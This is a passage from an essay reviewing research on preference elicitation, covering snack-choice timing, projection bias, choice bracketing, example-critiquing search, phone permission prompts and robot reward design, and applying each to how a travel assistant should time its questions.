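The other cause that Read and Loewenstein propose is choice bracketing, the way people group choices in their minds. They tested it at Halloween in two neighbouring houses. Thirteen children chose two chocolate bars at one house, and 25 chose one bar at each house. All 13 took two different bars, but only 12 of the 25 did. The groups were small, and the researchers assigned children mostly by the direction they were walking. Still, delay can't explain the difference, because the separate choices were less than a minute apart. Choosing both bars together seems to have been enough on its own to make the children want one of each.

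Wanting less variety on the day doesn't quite prove that people enjoyed their snacks less. Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001), in *Which Is Better*, measured enjoyment more directly by asking people to rate what they had chosen. In one experiment, people picked two audio tracks to hear one after the other. They liked sets with little variety most, but were more likely to choose high-variety sets when they picked both tracks at once. In the other, people who chose all their gambles at once took far more with a low average payout, and rated their enjoyment lower, than people who chose one at a time. The track ratings also suggest that people are more satisfied when they choose one at a time.

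These ratings might have been different if people had given them later. Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *A Variety of Effects*, discuss earlier findings that people remember varied sequences as more enjoyable than they found them at the time. Two travellers who eat at the same seafood restaurant on all three nights in Savannah may enjoy each dinner more than if they had tried different restaurants, but they might have remembered the more varied trip more fondly.

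The wording of an early question also matters. Read and Loewenstein asked one group to choose a snack for that day and predict, without committing themselves, what they would choose in the following weeks. On a scale from 1 (the same snack three times) to 3 (three different snacks), their predictions averaged 1.90, compared with 2.27 for simultaneous choosers and 1.61 for ordinary sequential choosers. An assistant might therefore learn more by asking "what do you think you'll feel like on Friday?" than by saying "choose your Friday dinner now". But the people who made predictions later chose almost exactly as much variety as they had predicted, and more than the ordinary sequential choosers, so the question may have changed what they did.

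### Hunger and delay

Hunger affects what people want, and it changes within hours. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam free snacks, either fruit or something unhealthy such as chocolate bars or crisps. Each person chose a snack a week in advance, either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. They knew at which of those two times of day the snack would arrive. When it arrived, the researchers let them choose again, as if for the first time.

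| State at first choice | State at delivery | Chose fruit in advance | Fruit choosers who switched to an unhealthy snack | Unhealthy choosers who switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 74% | 62% | 8% |

The early choices show an empathy gap, a failure to imagine wanting something in a different state. Among people who would be hungry at delivery, only 22% of those who were hungry when they first chose picked fruit, compared with 44% of those who had just eaten, though their hunger at that time should have been irrelevant. People did take their future hunger into account, but their present hunger also affected their choices.

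Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) call this projection bias and give it a simple form in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*:

predicted desire = (1 − α) × desire in the future state + α × desire in the present state.

The parameter α ranges from 0, for someone who predicts their future feelings perfectly, to 1, for someone who assumes that they will always feel as they do now. In Read and van Leeuwen's analysis, present hunger raised the proportion of unhealthy choices by 0.19 and future hunger raised it by 0.32. If misprediction explains the whole effect of present hunger, α is about 0.19/(0.19 + 0.32), or 0.37. This estimate is rough because the two effects did not differ significantly and the researchers used time of day as a stand-in for hunger.

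The switching was much greater a week later. From the percentages in the table, about 70 of the 99 people who had asked for fruit took an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Some people change their answers whenever a question is repeated, as discussed in the previous section, but that would produce changes in both directions.

An empathy gap can't explain most of this switching. People who were hungry both times already knew what hunger felt like when they first chose, yet most of those who had asked for fruit still changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to an immediacy effect, the extra weight that people give to whatever happens now. Beshears and colleagues' investment similarly looked worthwhile in advance but not on the day. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, because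 they know how strong the desire is and are willing to resist it next week but not today.

It therefore matters a great deal which interval an assistant shortens by waiting. Asking about dinner or a taxi on the day closes the empathy gap, because the person is about to have what they are choosing. Asking about a hotel at the moment of booking brings the question close to the purchase, but the stay may still be three weeks away. The traveller, who may be hungry or bored when booking, still has to imagine being tired after the flight, so for most hotel bookings the gap stays open. The gap is much wider for patients who write down treatment wishes while they are healthy.

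### Answers with and without real consequences

Early questions are often hypothetical, and people tend to overstate what they would pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared stated with actual payments across 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, and a few very large overstatements pulled the average up to 2.60. The gap seems smaller for consumer goods, averaging 21% across 77 studies in *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020). That paper also found more overstatement when researchers inferred a price from hypothetical choices than when they asked for one directly. Asking people to choose between two invented hotels instead of asking for their budget may therefore make this bias worse, even if it helps with others.

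On these figures, a traveller who says they would pay $140 for a room might actually pay about $115. The traveller in the previous section did the opposite, setting a limit of $110 and then picking a room at $140. These studies mostly ask how much a particular product is worth to someone, whereas a budget is a ceiling that the person hopes not to reach. An up-front question is also not hypothetical when a two-phase assistant will act on the answer.

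People's moral choices also differ from what they say in advance, but the direction of the difference varies. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) studied people who could give up money to spare someone else painful electric shocks. People gave up less when the money and shocks were real than they said they would in a hypothetical version. As the researchers added detail about the situation to the hypothetical question, the answers moved closer to what people did. Part of the difference therefore comes from vague questions rather than real stakes, and an assistant can make its questions more specific in advance.

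In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) put 192 students in front of two cages, one containing five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter told them that the five would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to redirect it to the one. No mouse received a shock, but the students did not know that. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation, and they were twice as likely to say they would not press the button as the students in front of the cages were to leave it unpressed.

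One or two weeks before the experiment, the 192 students had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas of the same type, in which sacrificing one victim would save several. Their ratings did not predict whether they pressed the button. However, the earlier questions were about runaway trolleys and the like rather than mice, which weakens this result as evidence against early answers. Similarly, a traveller's general views on comfort might not predict which room they book, even if a question about that room a week earlier would have predicted it well.

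People don't always become more willing to cause harm when the situation is real. Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014) found the opposite of Bostyn and colleagues' result when the victims were children in a Ugandan orphanage who would lose a meal. It's also unclear whether the real decision is the better answer. Someone who keeps the money while another person receives shocks may regret it that evening and think their hypothetical answer was right.

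### Ends at a distance, practicalities up close

Construal level theory offers a more general explanation for why early and late answers differ. According to the theory, people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. They focus on how desirable an outcome is when it is far off, and on how easy it is to get when it is near. Liberman and Trope (1998) tested this in *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future Decisions*, partly by asking students about course assignments. The students gave more weight to whether the topic was interesting when the assignment was weeks away, and more weight to whether the work was easy when it was close.

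The theory predicts that a traveller will be drawn to "a charming old inn" in an early questionnaire and to "ten minutes from the airport" on the day. It doesn't imply that either answer is better. On the day, the traveller may properly consider a difficult journey they ignored earlier, or may give up the purpose of the trip to avoid some inconvenience.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) combined 267 experiments and found a medium-sized effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed these data to allow for journals publishing positive results more readily, and concluded that the literature substantially overestimates both the effect and the evidence for it. An assistant should not assume that people forget practicalities just because a trip is far off.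 When people leave these out, a simpler explanation may be that the question was vague, as in FeldmanHall and colleagues' first hypothetical version.

### Early answers as protection from impulses

The Amsterdam employees asked for more fruit when they chose in advance, and many people would call those the better choices. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, found a similar pattern with real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films, and between lottery tickets that paid out instantly and tickets for a later prize draw. They use "virtue" for an option with a small immediate cost and a large later benefit, and "vice" for one with a small immediate benefit and a large later cost. People chose more virtues when they made several choices at once than when they made them one at a time.

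Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman leave open whether choices made in advance or at the moment come closer to what people really want. Someone who orders a three-hour documentary for Thursday may have a considered taste for such films, or may just want to be the kind of person who watches them. To show that people endorse their early choices, researchers need evidence besides the choices themselves.

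DVD rentals provide a little evidence. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, followed 4,474 customers of an Australian company that rented films by post. Customers paid a flat monthly fee and could keep three films at a time for as long as they liked. Renting a film was an advance choice, and deciding which of the three to watch was an immediate one. The same customer tended to keep a documentary longer than an action film, which suggests that they put off watching it. This difference shrank as customers gained experience. Milkman and colleagues infer that customers were learning to control a bias, because they would have had no reason to change if the delay had been a sensible plan.

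The effect was much smaller than with the snacks. About 12% of the time, customers returned two films in the reverse of the order in which they had rented them, and renting the more highbrow film first raised that probability by only 1.3%. With money, the immediacy effect may not appear at all. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) had people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, first weeks in advance and again just before the smaller payment was due. People were as likely to switch to the larger, later sum as to the smaller, sooner one. This may be because people don't consume a payment on the spot, as they can a chocolate bar. If so, the effect would be weaker for booking a flight than for ordering room service at midnight.

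Some people want to restrict their later choices. Milkman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a bank in the Philippines offered former clients savings accounts that committed them to saving. Among women, those whose answers to earlier questions showed more present bias were more likely to accept. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) found that students set themselves binding deadlines for coursework, even though they would lose marks for missing one. These people evidently gave their early preferences priority over their later ones. But they chose to commit themselves, whereas someone who fills in an opening questionnaire may not want an assistant to enforce their answers.

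An early choice may have some effect even if people can change it later. Among the Amsterdam employees who were not hungry when the snacks arrived, those who had chosen in advance on a full stomach ended up with fewer unhealthy snacks than those who had chosen while hungry (about 70% against 82%, judging by the table). Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people start from their earlier plan and then adjust it, though they noticed this pattern only after seeing the data. If they are right, asking someone early whether they want to eat well on a trip could help them do so, even if the assistant lets them change every order.

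### Trade-offs across several choices

Batching made the students pick too many kinds of snack, but considering each choice in isolation may be a worse error. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) calls this narrow bracketing, and calls weighing the combined consequences of several choices broad bracketing. It concludes that broad bracketing generally leads to better outcomes because it lets people take everything into account. This matters more for a flight and a hotel paid for from the same $1,400 than for snacks eaten a week apart, which hardly affect one another.

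Tversky and Kahneman (1981) give a clear example of what narrow bracketing can cost in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then answer both:

- Gain $240 for certain, or take a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- Lose $750 for certain, or take a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people preferred the certain gain and the risky loss, and 73% chose both. Together these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options that most people rejected give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and showed people the two combinations, everyone chose the better one.

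The 150 people saw both decisions together, so batching alone did not lead them to combine the two. *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) found that narrow bracketing is common in experiments on investing, sharing money and shopping. It best described 74% of participants, and broad bracketing 13%. A travel assistant that asks about the flight, the hotel and the meals in one message will therefore often get three answers that don't fit together.

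Suppose a direct flight to Savannah costs the two travellers $760 and one with a connection $500, and three nights in a hotel cost $540 by the river or $330 further out. If asked about the flight and the hotel separately, they may want both the direct flight and the riverside hotel, which leaves $100 for three days of meals. If the assistant asks about each item only when it is about to book it, they will probably get the direct flight merely because flights come first. It would do better to show them two complete trips, one with the direct flight and the cheaper hotel, which leaves $310 for meals, and one with the connection and the riverside hotel, which leaves $360.

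The assistant needs real prices to put these trips together, so it can't ask this question until it has searched. It must ask before it buys the flight, because that purchase rules out one of the trips. A question asked at this point is both situated and part of a batch.

Dividing a batch can distort answers too. Read and Loewenstein report an experiment in which people imagined attending a week-long conference and ordered their desserts in advance. Those who saw the whole week as one list ordered 2.3 rich bread puddings on average, and those who saw weekdays and the weekend as separate lists ordered 4. People seemed to allow themselves a certain number of treats per list. An assistant that plans a holiday day by day may therefore book more treats for the same person than one that plans it all at once.

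### Preferences that each timing distorts

Early answers are least reliable about things people will have repeatedly and about wants that depend on a passing state. Someone planning a week of dinners is likely to ask for too much variety, and to order too much if they are hungry while planning. Waiting until each dinner to ask them would correct both errors. Early answers about prices are also suspect when nothing depends on them, although a person who expects the assistant to spend the money has a reason to answer carefully.

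Answers given at the moment of choice are least reliable when the pleasure is immediate and the downside comes later, and when one purchase limits the next. If an assistant offers dessert every evening, the traveller will buy more than planned, and if it asks about each booking separately, it may spend the hotel money on the flight. Overspending on the flight is the clearer error, because travellers who saw the total would probably reject that combination of bookings whether they were asked in advance or at the moment.

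Many practical preferences fall into neither group. A traveller who needs a step-free room, or always takes the aisle seat, has no obvious reason to answer differently in the week before a trip. None of these experiments tested such preferences. An assistant that saved questions about them for later would interrupt people and probably get no better answers.

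## Experiments with shopping tools, phone permissions and robots

Snacks were convenient for experiments on timing because everyone knew what they would taste like. A student looking for a flat in an unfamiliar city doesn't know what is available, and someone opening a new app may not know why it needs their location. Software designers have long studied how to question people who lack this kind of knowledge. Most of their experiments asked the question at the same point and varied what people could see when they answered, so they tested concreteness more than timing. Phone permissions are the main exception, because exactly the same request can appear early or late.

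### Choosing a flat by criticising examples

Many shopping sites first have users fill in a form about price, size and so on, then list the products that fit the answers best. Example critiquing instead gives people something to react to. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) describes it as a loop. Someone looking for a flat starts by stating whatever preferences come to mind, perhaps only that the rent should be low. The program ranks the flats accordingly and shows the best few. The user then says what is wrong with one of them, or what is attractive about it. The program records this, ranks all the flats again and shows a new selection, and the process repeats until the user picks one. Users can withdraw or change a preference at any point, and they never have to answer a question they have no view on.

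The program gives a flat a penalty for each preference it violates, so a flat with one fault can still rank first. In an example from Viappiani and colleagues, a student chooses among seven flats. She wants a low rent, no furniture and a journey of less than ten minutes to the university. With the invented penalties used here, each 100 francs above the lowest rent adds one point, furniture adds three, and a journey of ten minutes or more adds one. These penalties make flat 4 her best choice, as in the original example.

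| Flat | Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished | Penalty on her real preferences | Penalty if she asks for an apartment instead of no furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No | **2** | 5 |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No | 3.5 | 3.5 |
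| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No | 4 | 4 |

At first she mentions only the rent, so the program shows her flat 1. She objects to the furniture. Flats 3 and 4 now tie, and the program shows her flat 3 because it comes first in the list. She says it is too far away, which leaves flat 4 as the best option.

Suppose a form begins by asking whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't care, but she knows that apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished, so she answers "apartment". This is a means objective (the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's term), a stated wish that stands in for the real one because the person believes the two go together. If the program gives three penalty points to everything that isn't an apartment, and has no record that she wants an unfurnished place, it ranks flat 3 first. She pays the same rent as for flat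 4 and lives nine minutes further away. If a long journey added three penalty points instead of one, she would end up in flat 7 and pay 200 francs more.

Her answer was not careless. "Apartment" and "unfurnished" lead to the same result for six of the seven flats and differ only on flat 4, the one she should take. An assistant that checked her answer against a few typical flats would probably find nothing wrong with it.

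The program also has to keep a record of her criticisms. Some versions of example critiquing don't, and they pick the most similar flat to the current one from those that fix the latest complaint. The student would then go from flat 1 to flat 3 by asking for no furniture, and from flat 3 to flat 7 by asking for a shorter journey. When she complained about the rent, the program would take her back to flat 3. She could alternate between flats 3 and 7 indefinitely without seeing flat 4.

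### Means objectives and the wording of early questions

Travel forms create means objectives too. Faltings, Pu and Zhang, in *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints*, describe a traveller who has to arrive by 15:00, but whose booking tool asks when he wants to depart. He assumes the trip involves a change of planes and takes about five hours, so he answers 10:00. A new direct flight that leaves at 12:30 and lands at 14:30 would suit him better, but the tool won't find it because it searches for departures around 10:00.

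He made the mistake because he was asked about departure times without knowing how they would affect his arrival. Asking early was not itself the problem, since the tool would have found the direct flight if it had asked him that same day when he needed to arrive. Asking about departure times later would also have worked if he could see the timetable. An assistant can prevent such mistakes by asking about the goal instead or by providing the missing information, only some of which has to wait until the moment of choice.

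Keeney's advice partly favours early questions. Pu and Chen (2008), in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, give the example of a shopper who wants room for baggage and decides on a minivan, ruling out a station wagon that might have suited them too. They cite Keeney's warning that people should not let the available alternatives distract them too soon from clarifying their values. A traveller who first sees riverside hotels may start comparing balconies and forget that the purpose of the trip was to visit a relative across town. A general question about the purpose is therefore worth asking first, as long as the assistant doesn't rely on the answer alone to choose the hotel.

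Other preferences escape even a well-worded question, because nobody thinks of them. Faltings and colleagues mention a traveller who states no preference about where to change planes until the program proposes an airport he dislikes. They also work through a choice of four flats by someone who works in the city centre. The program scores each flat as

(700 − rent) + 20 × (area in square metres − 30) + location,

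where location is worth 200 points in the centre, 100 in the town of Morges and 0 in Renens. A flat in Morges with 30 square metres and a rent of 900 scores −200 + 0 + 100 = −100, the lowest of the four. The person then realises that Morges has the best school for their children and adds 200 points for it. The flat now scores 100 and moves from last place to first, ahead of two flats with 0 and one with −20.

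In this case the preference for a good school presumably existed all along, and the person only had to connect it with Morges. "Do you have children at school?" would have been a useful opening question. The dislike of an airport is harder to discover in advance. An assistant could ask about every airport where a connection is possible, but few travellers would tolerate that many questions when most of the airports will never come up. Waiting until an option violates a preference avoids many useless questions, even if people could have answered all of them correctly in advance.

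### The effect of examples on people's choices

Several user studies measured whether examples lead to better choices. In *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools*, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) compared an ordinary form with two versions of example critiquing. Example critiquing was almost three times as accurate as the form and took only slightly more effort. Accuracy in this line of research means the proportion of people whose choice with the tool matches the option they prefer after going through everything on offer, which is the closest available test of answer quality.

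In his doctoral thesis, *Preference-based search with suggestions*, Viappiani (2007) reports that means objectives led people who used common forms to state incorrect preferences and choose badly. He also found that 79% of preferences emerged when people reacted positively to an example that showed them an opportunity they had not considered. An assistant that shows only the closest matches to a request may therefore miss most of the preferences its user would have gone on to state. A traveller who asks for a cheap hotel and sees only cheap hotels far from the centre may never mention wanting to walk to dinner.

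Viappiani and colleagues developed a way to choose examples for what they might bring out. After the student has asked only for a low rent, the program estimates how likely each flat is to become the best one once she reveals another preference. It assumes a 50% chance that she cares about each of the remaining features. If she does care, the chance that her preference lifts flat 4 above the cheaper flats is 0.5 for the type of accommodation, 0.2 for the journey and 0.5 for furniture. The chance that at least one of these preferences exists and favours flat 4 is

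1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5)(1 − 0.5 × 0.2)(1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49.

Flat 3 scores 0.45, and flats 5 and 7 score zero because cheaper flats already offer similar features. The program therefore suggests flat 4 before the student has mentioned furniture or distance.

They tested this in an online trial with real student housing and 63 active users. People began with slightly more than two preferences on average. During the search, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 more, compared with 0.64 for those who did not. A form that accepted only the initial preferences would have missed these additions.

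A supervised study with 40 students also measured decision accuracy. Each student searched for a flat twice, once with six close matches on the screen and once with three matches and three suggestions. They then examined all 100 flats and said which they really preferred.

| Order of the two searches | Found their preferred flat in the first search | Found it in the second search |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
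| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

Practice is an unlikely explanation for the rise from 45% to 80% on the second search, because the other group also searched twice and did not improve. The gap between the groups was also large on their first searches (45% against 72%), where practice could not have played a part. But with about 20 students in each group, chance could produce a gap of that size.

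Students who stated more preferences tended to make better choices. Among those who failed to find their preferred flat in their first search, 83% of those who stated more preferences in their second search found it that time, compared with 45% of the rest. Suggestions did not slow students down. Those who had them in their first search took 7 minutes 39 seconds on average, half a minute less than those who did not.

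All these students were looking at real flats, with or without suggestions, so the result shows that the choice of examples matters. The evidence that examples work better than forms comes from the separate comparison with an ordinary form. The benchmark is also limited because students judged the full list straight after searching, without having lived in any of the flats. They might have changed their minds about the journey after making it regularly through a winter.

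With the suggestions, students chose flats that cost about 7% more on average. Viappiani and colleagues take this as a sign of satisfaction, on the grounds that people pay more only for something they like better. But the suggestions could also have talked students into spending more. The students' later review of all the flats counts against this, because suggestions that had only raised their spending should not have led so many to the flat they preferred overall. However, the review took place in the same session, so the suggestions might have influenced it too.

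Pu and Chen report that in an earlier study every user changed at least one initial preference before finding a product. Many did so because no product satisfied everything they had asked for. Their first answers may still have been accurate, since a traveller who raises a budget from $110 to $130 may still wish that rooms cost $110. But an assistant also needs instructions on which preference to give up when two conflict, and few people can work that out until they see the conflict.

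This method takes several rounds of interaction, though good design can reduce the number. Some programs offer combined criticisms, such as "cheaper, but with a slower processor", which let users change several features at once. In one trial that Pu and Chen cite, people who often used these needed 6 rounds instead of 29, although those who chose to use them may have differed from the others. *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems*, by Chen and Pu, reports a study of 44 users in which people spent less time and effort when the program fitted its suggested criticisms to their preferences. An assistant that asks along the way can do the same by offering the few changes a traveller is most likely to want.

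None of these studies tested whether it matters how far in advance people are asked. People filled in the form or criticised examples in the same sitting as they chose. The forms failed even though the choice was only minutes away, because they didn't show people any flats. If the student had criticised last month's listings, she would still have discovered that she wanted an unfurnished flat, though those flats might all have gone by the time she moved. Viappiani and colleagues limit their claims to people who don't know the market well and to purchases of low or medium cost. They expect careful questionnaires to work better for very important decisions by people who understand their own preferences.

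### Phone permissions early and late

Phone permissions allow a cleaner comparison. Until 2015, Android users had to accept all of an app's permissions at installation or give up the app. Since then, apps have asked for permissions while running. A developer can ask for the camera as soon as the app opens, or wait until the user taps a button that needs it. The developer can also add a short reason, such as needing the camera to take new photos.

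*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) began by examining how developers ask for permissions. Among 2,569 requests in popular apps, 70% appeared up front, though the search method found early requests more easily than late ones. Only 16% came with an explanation, and about half of those said little more than that the app needed the permission to work.

Elbitar and colleagues then ran an experiment with 473 people and interactive mock-ups of 30 apps. Each participant used four apps, with a goal such as setting up a conference call. The apps requested permissions either up front or in context, and either with or without a reason, so each participant saw all four combinations. Participants said whether they would grant each permission and rated their decisions on scales from 1 to 7, which the researchers adapted from a questionnaire for patients choosing a treatment.

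Asking in context multiplied the odds that people granted a permission by 1.48, and giving a reason multiplied them by 2.73. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. People granted 74% of requests made up front without a reason, which is odds of about 2.8 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.48 gives 4.2 to 1, or 81%, and multiplying them by 2.73 instead gives 7.8 to 1, or 89%. Multiplying by both gives 11.5 to 1, or 92%, which matches the figure Elbitar and colleagues report.

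Based on their statistical models, the table shows how far each rating differs from the rating for an up-front request with no reason.

| | In context, no reason | Up front, with a reason | In context, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | +0.30 | +0.66 | +0.59 |
| Understanding why the app asks | +0.36 | +0.93 | +0.92 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | +0.08 | +0.18 | +0.06 |

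Asking for a permission when it was needed, rather than at launch, helped people feel informed and understand the request, but only when the app gave no reason. An early request with a reason raised both ratings about twice as much as a late request without one. Timing had no significant effect on satisfaction, and neither timing nor reasons affected whether people felt in control. The context probably works as an implicit reason. Someone who has just tapped "scan a document" can guess why the app needs the camera, and a sentence at launch gives them the same information.

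The experiment may understate the effect of timing. Before using each app, participants answered questions about the permission it would request, including how sensitive they found it. People in the in-context condition had therefore already thought about the request. The apps were also mock-ups, so granting a permission did not expose anyone's real contacts or location.

### Why more permission is not a better answer

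A developer would count the rise from 74% to 92% as a success, but it doesn't measure whether people answered well. When a torch app asks for access to someone's contacts, for example, the best answer is no, so a method that makes people more likely to agree makes their answers worse. To measure answer quality, researchers would have to know which requests each person would still accept after learning what the app does with the data. Elbitar and colleagues are careful to say that asking in context mainly benefits developers.

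Their own data are a reason for caution, because people who granted a permission felt less satisfied with their decision and less in control of it than those who refused, although they felt better informed. Some may have agreed in order to finish the task. Late requests are especially likely to get this kind of agreement, since refusing can stop people halfway through what they were doing. A traveller who has already chosen seats and entered both passengers' names is under similar pressure when an assistant asks about an extra charge.

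Explanations can mislead people as well as inform them. When participants were asked to recall the explanation they had read, only 49% of their answers were correct, and 37% of participants thought the explanation came from the phone's operating system, when the app's developer had written it. Some people may have trusted the explanation because they mistook its author. An assistant that explains its questions should expect users to take in about half of what it says, and should avoid presenting a hotel's sales pitch as its own advice.

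In *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs Using In-Context Surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 phone users for six weeks and asked about their permission decisions immediately after they made them. The participants accepted 84% of requests and were comfortable with 90% of those acceptances. The rest were reluctant, so a simple count of acceptances is a poor measure of what people want. All the permission requests came while people were using their phones, so the study can't show that asking in advance would have done worse. A common reason for refusing was that people knew they could change the setting later, which suggests that some of them treated a refusal as provisional.

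Information can also come too early for people to take it in. In *The Impact of Timing on the Salience of Smartphone App Privacy Notices*, Balebako, Schaub and colleagues (2015) had people install and play a history quiz, either on their own phones or in an online simulation. People remembered a privacy notice better when it appeared during the game than when it appeared in the app store. Improving the app store notice helped, but people still remembered it less well. Recall measures attention rather than the quality of a decision, but people can hardly use a notice they have forgotten.

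Waiting can be just as bad if people have already made up their minds. Egelman, Tsai and colleagues (2009), in *Timing Is Everything?*, gave online shoppers ratings of how well each shop protected their privacy. People who saw the ratings next to their search results paid more for privacy than people who saw them only after choosing a shop. The difference was smaller for shoppers who were willing to look at several sites. A traveller should likewise learn about a hotel's $40 parking charge while comparing hotels. Showing it on the payment page puts it closer to the purchase, but the traveller would then have to restart the search to act on it.

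People also respond to such questions very differently. Differences between individuals accounted for 49% of the variation in decisions in the experiment by Elbitar and colleagues, who suggest letting users set when they see permission requests and whether they want reasons. A travel assistant would then ask one more question up front, about when to ask the others. Most people could probably answer it, because they know how much they dislike interruptions.

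### Rewards for one environment at a time

Robot designers often have to say what they want in advance, by writing a reward function before the robot starts work. That function has to produce good behaviour in places the designers have not seen. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, compared two ways of writing one. In the usual method, people adjusted a single reward function until it worked in every sample environment. In the alternative, they wrote a separate reward function for each environment, and a program inferred a common one.

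The program treats each reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and takes into account where the designer was looking when they wrote it. With θ again standing for what the person wants, rᵢ for the reward function they write and Mᵢ for the environment they write it for, the program computes

P(θ | r₁, …, rₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(r₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(rₙ | θ, Mₙ).

The program assumes that people are more likely to write a reward function if it leads to the behaviour they want in the environment they are writing it for. Suppose a robot arm carries coffee in two kitchens, and only the first has a laptop on the table. In the second kitchen, the arm moves in the same way whether the function penalises passing over laptops heavily or not at all. The program therefore can't use the designer's penalty for the second kitchen to infer how much the arm should avoid laptops, and relies on the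 first kitchen instead.

In the user studies, which covered a simple grid world and the movements of a robot arm, people worked faster with separate reward functions, found the task easier and produced better solutions. The advantage was greatest when the problem divided into simpler parts. Some of it must come from having fewer numbers to consider at once, which would not apply to a simple choice between two hotels. But the principle still applies there, so when a traveller says that comfort matters more than price, an assistant should store the range of prices on the screen along with the answer.

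In these studies, the designers answered concrete questions about all the environments in one batch, before the robot had to act. Dividing the problem by case therefore gave them one advantage of situated questions without making them wait for each situation to arise.

Sample environments help only if they include the difficult ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who plans for a robot to cross grass and dirt but never thinks about lava. The reward function therefore omits lava, but the robot would be wrong to conclude that the designer doesn't mind if it drives through some. The paper's program allows for several possible values for lava and avoids it when planning cautiously. A robot that could ask would do better to find out whether the designer left lava out on purpose. The same doubt arises when a traveller answers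 questions without mentioning stairs.

Designers normally write a reward function, discover much later that it goes wrong in some unusual environment, and revise it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that searches for environments likely to expose a fault and shows them to the designer during development. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly than the usual process. This partly answers the objection by Woodward and colleagues that designers give their information when they know least about what the machine needs. The designer still answers early, but about cases that would otherwise have caused trouble later.

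A travel assistant could use the same method with very little simulation. Before the full search, it might ask whether the travellers would land at one in the morning to save $150. That exact flight doesn't have to exist for the question to be useful, as long as such flights are common and different answers would change the search. The question would waste time if every flight from Newark to Savannah landed before dinner.

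### What a question should contain

Robots also interrupt people to ask for help, and the content of the question affects the answers. In *How Robots' Questions Affect the Accuracy of the Human Responses*, Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009) studied a robot that asked people to identify objects while they were busy with another task. They varied the information the robot gave with each question, such as the context and its own prediction, and found that this information could make the answers more accurate. Asking at the right place and time was therefore not enough, because people concentrating on something else may not notice which object the robot means or what information it already has.

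The robot's questions had correct answers, which makes accuracy easy to measure but limits what the experiment can show about preferences. A person can look at a block and disagree with a robot's guess that it is a cylinder. But when an assistant guesses that a traveller would like the hotel by the river, the traveller may have no settled preference to check the guess against and may simply adopt it. Giving context is safer than giving a prediction when someone is still making up their mind.

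An assistant can give much of this context before the traveller makes the final choice. When it asks "Would you rather stay by the river or further out?", it could show two typical hotels, one at $180 a night and one at $110, and explain that it is asking because the more expensive one would leave less money for meals. The studies of flats, permissions and reward functions suggest this may recover much of the benefit of waiting, while still letting travellers answer everything in one sitting.

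This is an inference from separate experiments. A direct test would show some people the two hotels a week early and others the same two hotels on the day, and compare both groups with people who answered the general question. It would also have to check the answers against a later judgement, for the same reasons that granted permissions are a poor measure.

Sometimes the assistant will still have to ask again. If a festival raises the riverside price from $180 to $290, the assistant has a good reason to interrupt the travellers, but only about the hotel. It can keep their answers about the aisle seat and the late arrival, because the festival doesn't affect either.

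## Patients who stated their treatment wishes in advance

In most of the experiments on flats and phone permissions, people answered only minutes before they chose. Doctors have long asked patients which treatments they would want if they were critically ill and could not speak for themselves, and the answers may not matter for years.

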